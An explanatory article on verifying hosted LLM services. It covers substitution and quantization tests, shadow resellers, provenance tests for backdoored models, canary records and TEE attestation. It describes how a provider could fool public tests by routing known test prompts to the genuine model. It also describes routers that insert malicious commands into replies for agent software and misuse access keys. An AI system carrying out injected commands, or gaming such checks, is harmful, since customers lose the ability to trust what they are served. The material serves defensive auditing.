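Asking a hosted model to identify itself isn't a reliable way to check it. Cai and colleagues gave models from three other companies a hidden instruction to call themselves LLaMA, and the models usually did. Direct questions about a model's size or precision got correct answers less than 5% of the time.

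Comparing replies word for word with those from the official service doesn't work either. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which an open-weight model, with random choice turned off, gave 80 different replies to the same input over 1,000 runs. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware changed a word, and then everything after it. Most tests therefore compare how often each answer appears.

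Suppose the official model, asked to pick A or B, picks A 60% of the time, and a cheaper model picks it 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of noticing the swap, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider, a tester needs this many replies from each side:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the official model picked A 90% of the time, about 17 replies from each side would be enough. But if the official model picked A 60% of the time and the provider swapped the model for only one request in five, the provider's rate would be 58%, and the tester would need about 9,500 replies from each side.

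Good tests therefore use questions that different models answer very differently. Miao and colleagues ask five questions, each with a short list of possible answers such as letters, numbers or colours, and repeat each one 50 times. They then compare these replies with 1,000 stored replies to each question from a trusted copy of the model. They tried this on all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models. For the four models whose costs they studied closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each test cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

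An earlier method used longer text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia snippets, collected about ten continuations of each, and counted how often the same word piece appeared in the same position. Across several kinds of quantization and watermarking (hidden marks in the text), the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%.

They then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, from nine companies, in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each test cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose versions all passed, and the paper discloses this.)

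Mild quantization is harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 samples from each version of a model, and the classifiers did no better than chance at telling an 8-bit copy from the original. With Gao and colleagues' test, they detected quantized copies of the smaller models less than 20% of the time. For a larger model, the test became useless once the provider used the quantized copy for only a fifth of requests.

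These copies can also be nearly as good as the originals. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found little relation between how far a host's answers strayed from the reference and how well it did on hard science questions. A customer who paid for full precision but got one of these copies has still been cheated, but the clinic's summaries might be no worse.

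### False alarms

An honest reseller may add an instruction to every request or change how much randomness the model uses, and either change can shift the answers enough to fail a test. When Miao and colleagues made moderate changes of this kind to a genuine DeepSeek model, such as asking for direct answers, their test flagged it at least 99% of the time.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this by asking about obscure numerical facts, such as (to invent an example) the year a small bridge opened. Every model has some facts it barely knows but still answers the same way each time, even if the answer is wrong. A different model is unlikely to make the same mistakes, and an added instruction about tone probably won't change them.

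Their test caught all 155 substitutions where the replacement model was cheaper or in the same price range, and most of those where it was more expensive. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. They then compared it with four other methods on five models, each with six combinations of instructions, randomness and added documents.

| Method | False alarms on genuine models | Substitutions caught |
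|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' test | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| LLMmap, which matches replies to a library of known models | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint, which rewords prompts and measures how the replies change | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
| IRIS, which uses models' habits when choosing at random | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |

Fang and colleagues chose these conditions and designed their test for them, so other people may not get a perfect score. The false alarms in the other rows are a good reason not to accuse a provider after one failed test.

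### Unofficial resellers

Some resellers don't reveal where their access comes from. They often sell at a discount or to people in countries where the official service isn't available. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers. The operators of 15 didn't clearly identify themselves, and four of the 17 services have since shut down. OpenRouter doesn't count as a shadow API because it discloses its routes.

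Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from each of three of these resellers. LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 services to a model other than the one advertised. Two resellers' GPT-5, for example, looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial on services whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged only 3% of those that served the advertised model, but Fang and colleagues' results suggest that the error rate could be much higher in practice. Four of the 11 mismatches also pointed to a more expensive model than the one advertised, and a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to serve one. Some of the 11 are therefore probably mistakes, though it is unlikely that all are.

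The most worrying result for a clinic was on a test based on US medical licensing exams. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of the questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through all three resellers, although it passed the LLMmap identity test each time. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. A customer would have noticed the problem after trying a few dozen medical questions, but not by checking only the model's identity.

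Fang and colleagues tested 28 services on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of which were supposed to be Claude. On one platform, the supposed Claude Opus 4.6's answers differed from the genuine model's 47.9% of the time, while the genuine model's answers differed from its own earlier ones 4.3% of the time. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

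A reseller can do worse than swap the model. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers, which are services that pass requests on to a provider. Nine of the routers inserted malicious commands into replies for the customer's software to carry out, and 18 misused access keys that passed through them. The clinic's summariser only returns text, so inserted commands would do little harm, but the reseller would still see every note.

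### Checks by the model's developer

When a host runs an open-weight model badly, users tend to blame the developer, so Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publishes tests for the companies that host them. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some hosts of Kimi K2 matched Moonshot's own service only 61–72% of the time on a rough measure of tool use.

In tool use, a model calls other software to do something, such as look up a record. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* sends a host 2,000 conversations and checks whether the host's model calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's. The score falls if the host's model misses calls that Moonshot's made or adds calls that Moonshot's didn't. It also checks whether each call has the right format.

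Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a newer version with six checks. One tests image input, and another tests very long answers, which can expose faults that short tests miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot found that many poor scores came from users or hosts choosing the wrong randomness settings. An outdated chat template can also cause problems, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises people who run K2 with vLLM to get a version with the corrected template.

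Moonshot plans to publish a ranking of hosts. That would save the clinic from testing them itself and give hosts a reason to fix their mistakes. However, Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it would be ranking competitors. The tests are mostly public, so others can at least repeat them.

### How a provider could cheat on the test

Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can evade a public test by sending known test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. It could also give new customers the genuine model for a few weeks. Someone who asks for a random letter 50 times is easy to spot. Fang and colleagues' trivia questions look more natural, and a tester can generate new ones in private, but the researchers don't claim that a determined provider could never recognise them.

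Resellers are also harder to detect when they mix the two models. In simulations, Fang and colleagues needed two rounds of questions to catch 95% of resellers that used a budget model for 15–34% of requests (depending on the pair of models). If the substitute was of a similar class to the original, the share had to be 22–55% for two rounds to catch as many.

The clinic can best disguise its tests by making them look like its ordinary work. It could invent 50 patient notes, each with a known list of allergies and doses, and send a few every day among the real ones. A provider would struggle to tell them apart. The clinic could then see whether the summaries were getting worse, which it cares about more than identifying the model, though the test wouldn't do the latter.

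Karvonen and colleagues' stronger method for open-weight models checks replies after the customer receives them. A model normally chooses among likely words using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If the host uses a seed that the checker knows, the checker can run the same model on the same text and see which word it would choose each time. More than 98% of the choices match when the host is honest. In their tests, 300 tokens were enough to tell a 4-bit copy from the original model almost perfectly. The host can't prepare for the check because it doesn't know which replies the customer will check.

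The checker needs the weights and a computer that can run them, so this doesn't work for closed models such as Claude. A clinic with such a computer might not need a host, but a group of clinics could pay someone to check a sample for all of them.

In principle, a provider could instead supply a mathematical proof that it ran the right model, without revealing the weights, but producing such a proof is far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

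### Does one model come from another?

Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, and MedLab says it trained its own model from scratch. The clinic wants to know whether MedLab actually fine-tuned the backdoored model, but it can access MedLab's model only through an API.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this, which relies on fine-tuning usually changing only some of a model's behaviour. The tester sends MedLab's model and the suspected parent the same random prompts, avoiding those with an obvious next word, and counts how often the first word piece of their replies is the same. Unrelated models also match sometimes, so the tester compares MedLab's model with several unrelated control models too. If it matches the suspected parent significantly more often than it matches every control, the tester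 concludes that it came from that parent.

They tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. When the test reported a parent, it was right 90–95% of the time, and it found 80–90% of the true cases. A reported parent would therefore justify questioning MedLab, but not accusing the company of lying, since up to one report in ten is wrong.

The largest models in the study had 4 billion weights, far fewer than many models in use today. The researchers didn't test cases where a developer tries to hide a model's origin, and heavy fine-tuning can erase the resemblance. Two models trained on similar data may also agree more than the controls suggest.

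### Testing for training on customers' data

The clinic can plant a fake record to try to catch a provider that trains on its notes. It invents a patient, Orla Quint, gives her a random nine-digit record number and mentions both in notes that it sends to one provider only. When the provider releases a new model, the clinic asks it for Orla Quint's record number. A model not trained on the number would have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it by chance, so a correct answer would be very strong evidence that the notes had reached somebody's training data. Carlini and colleagues used the same method in *The Secret Sharer* (2019), planting random numbers in training text to measure how much a model memorised.

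A correct answer wouldn't show who was responsible, since a reseller or a hacker could have passed the notes on. Using a different number for each provider and reseller would narrow it down.

A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the provider didn't train on the notes. Models often fail to memorise something they have seen only once or twice. The provider may have removed numbers before training, or may block the model from repeating them. The provider may also have used the notes to train a model it hasn't released, or one that sorts requests instead of writing text.

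Membership inference tries to tell, without planting anything, whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The tester checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well compared with similar text that can't have been in the data. Duan and colleagues tested several such methods in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), and in most cases the methods did barely better than guessing. This is partly because large models are trained on most of their text only about once, and because an ordinary clinical note shares many phrases with notes that were never in the data.

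Most of these methods also need the probability the model gives to each word of the text, and hosted services usually share little of this information. In a March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned no probabilities.

Retention is even harder to test. A provider can store every note without changing the model or its replies, so the clinic can't detect the storage by questioning the model.

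### How confidential inference works

A customer can get better evidence if the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a computation and can attest which code is running. Running a model this way is called confidential inference. Details vary, but a typical service works like this:

1. The provider publishes the server's code and the hash that this code should produce, known as its measurement.
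2. The server starts inside the TEE. The hardware hashes the code as it loads and encrypts the server's memory, so the people who run the machine can't read it.
3. The server creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
4. The clinic's software sends a random number. The hardware signs a statement containing that number, the measurement and the server's public key. Because the number is new, the provider can't reuse an old statement.
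5. The clinic's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the measurement matches the published one.
6. If both checks pass, the clinic's software creates a new encryption key, locks it with the server's public key and sends it. It then uses the new key to encrypt the patient's note, which only the server inside the TEE can read.

If an engineer later adds a line of code that saves every note, the measurement changes and the clinic's software sends nothing. The server can also hash the weights and include the result in its statement. For an open-weight model, the clinic can compare that hash with the developer's signed list of files to identify the running model without test questions. For a closed model, an unchanged hash shows that the provider hasn't switched models since the last check, but it doesn't show that the model is the one advertised.

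The graphics processor has to be part of the protected system because it does most of the computation. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors support this. Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine from the cloud company's software and from other customers, needs a further feature, TDX Connect, to link it directly to a graphics processor. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a system that checks a model's files on a graphics processor but can't yet provide hardware proof of the check. The planned hardware proof depends on TDX Connect.

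Running a model in a TEE doesn't have to make the service much slower. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 with and without a TEE. With a single user, the TEE version produced 99 tokens a second instead of 117, a loss of 15%. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a provider works, the loss was under 3%. They didn't test models that need several processors.

Customers can already buy this. Phala, for example, sells access to models that run in TEEs, and Microsoft rents out protected machines on which customers can run a model themselves. Apple uses a similar design, Private Cloud Compute, for some of its own AI features.

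A reseller can use a TEE too. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a router whose operator can't read or change the messages that pass through it. The router blocked all four kinds of attack in the researchers' tests. But the company that runs the model still receives the notes, so the clinic would need that company's promises or a second TEE.

### What the customer still has to trust

An attestation shows which code is running, but somebody still has to read that code. If the published version saves notes to a disk outside the TEE, the measurement will match anyway. Each update produces a new measurement, so a clinic whose software accepts whatever value the provider publishes is relying on other people to notice a bad update. The provider can still see when the clinic sends notes and roughly how long they are.

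The clinic must also trust the chip maker, because anyone with the maker's signing keys could produce a false attestation. In October 2025, university researchers showed that an attacker might not need the maker's help. In an attack called TEE.fail, they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted a key that signs Intel's attestations. With that key, an attacker could make an unprotected server look protected, even one with an NVIDIA processor. Intel and AMD say that their TEEs aren't designed to withstand such physical attacks.

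The owner of a server in a data centre can open it up, which few hackers can do, and the owner may be the company the clinic wants protection from. A provider that rents its TEEs from a separate cloud company is therefore safer, because the provider's staff would have no access to the hardware and the cloud company would have to tamper with its own machines to read the notes.
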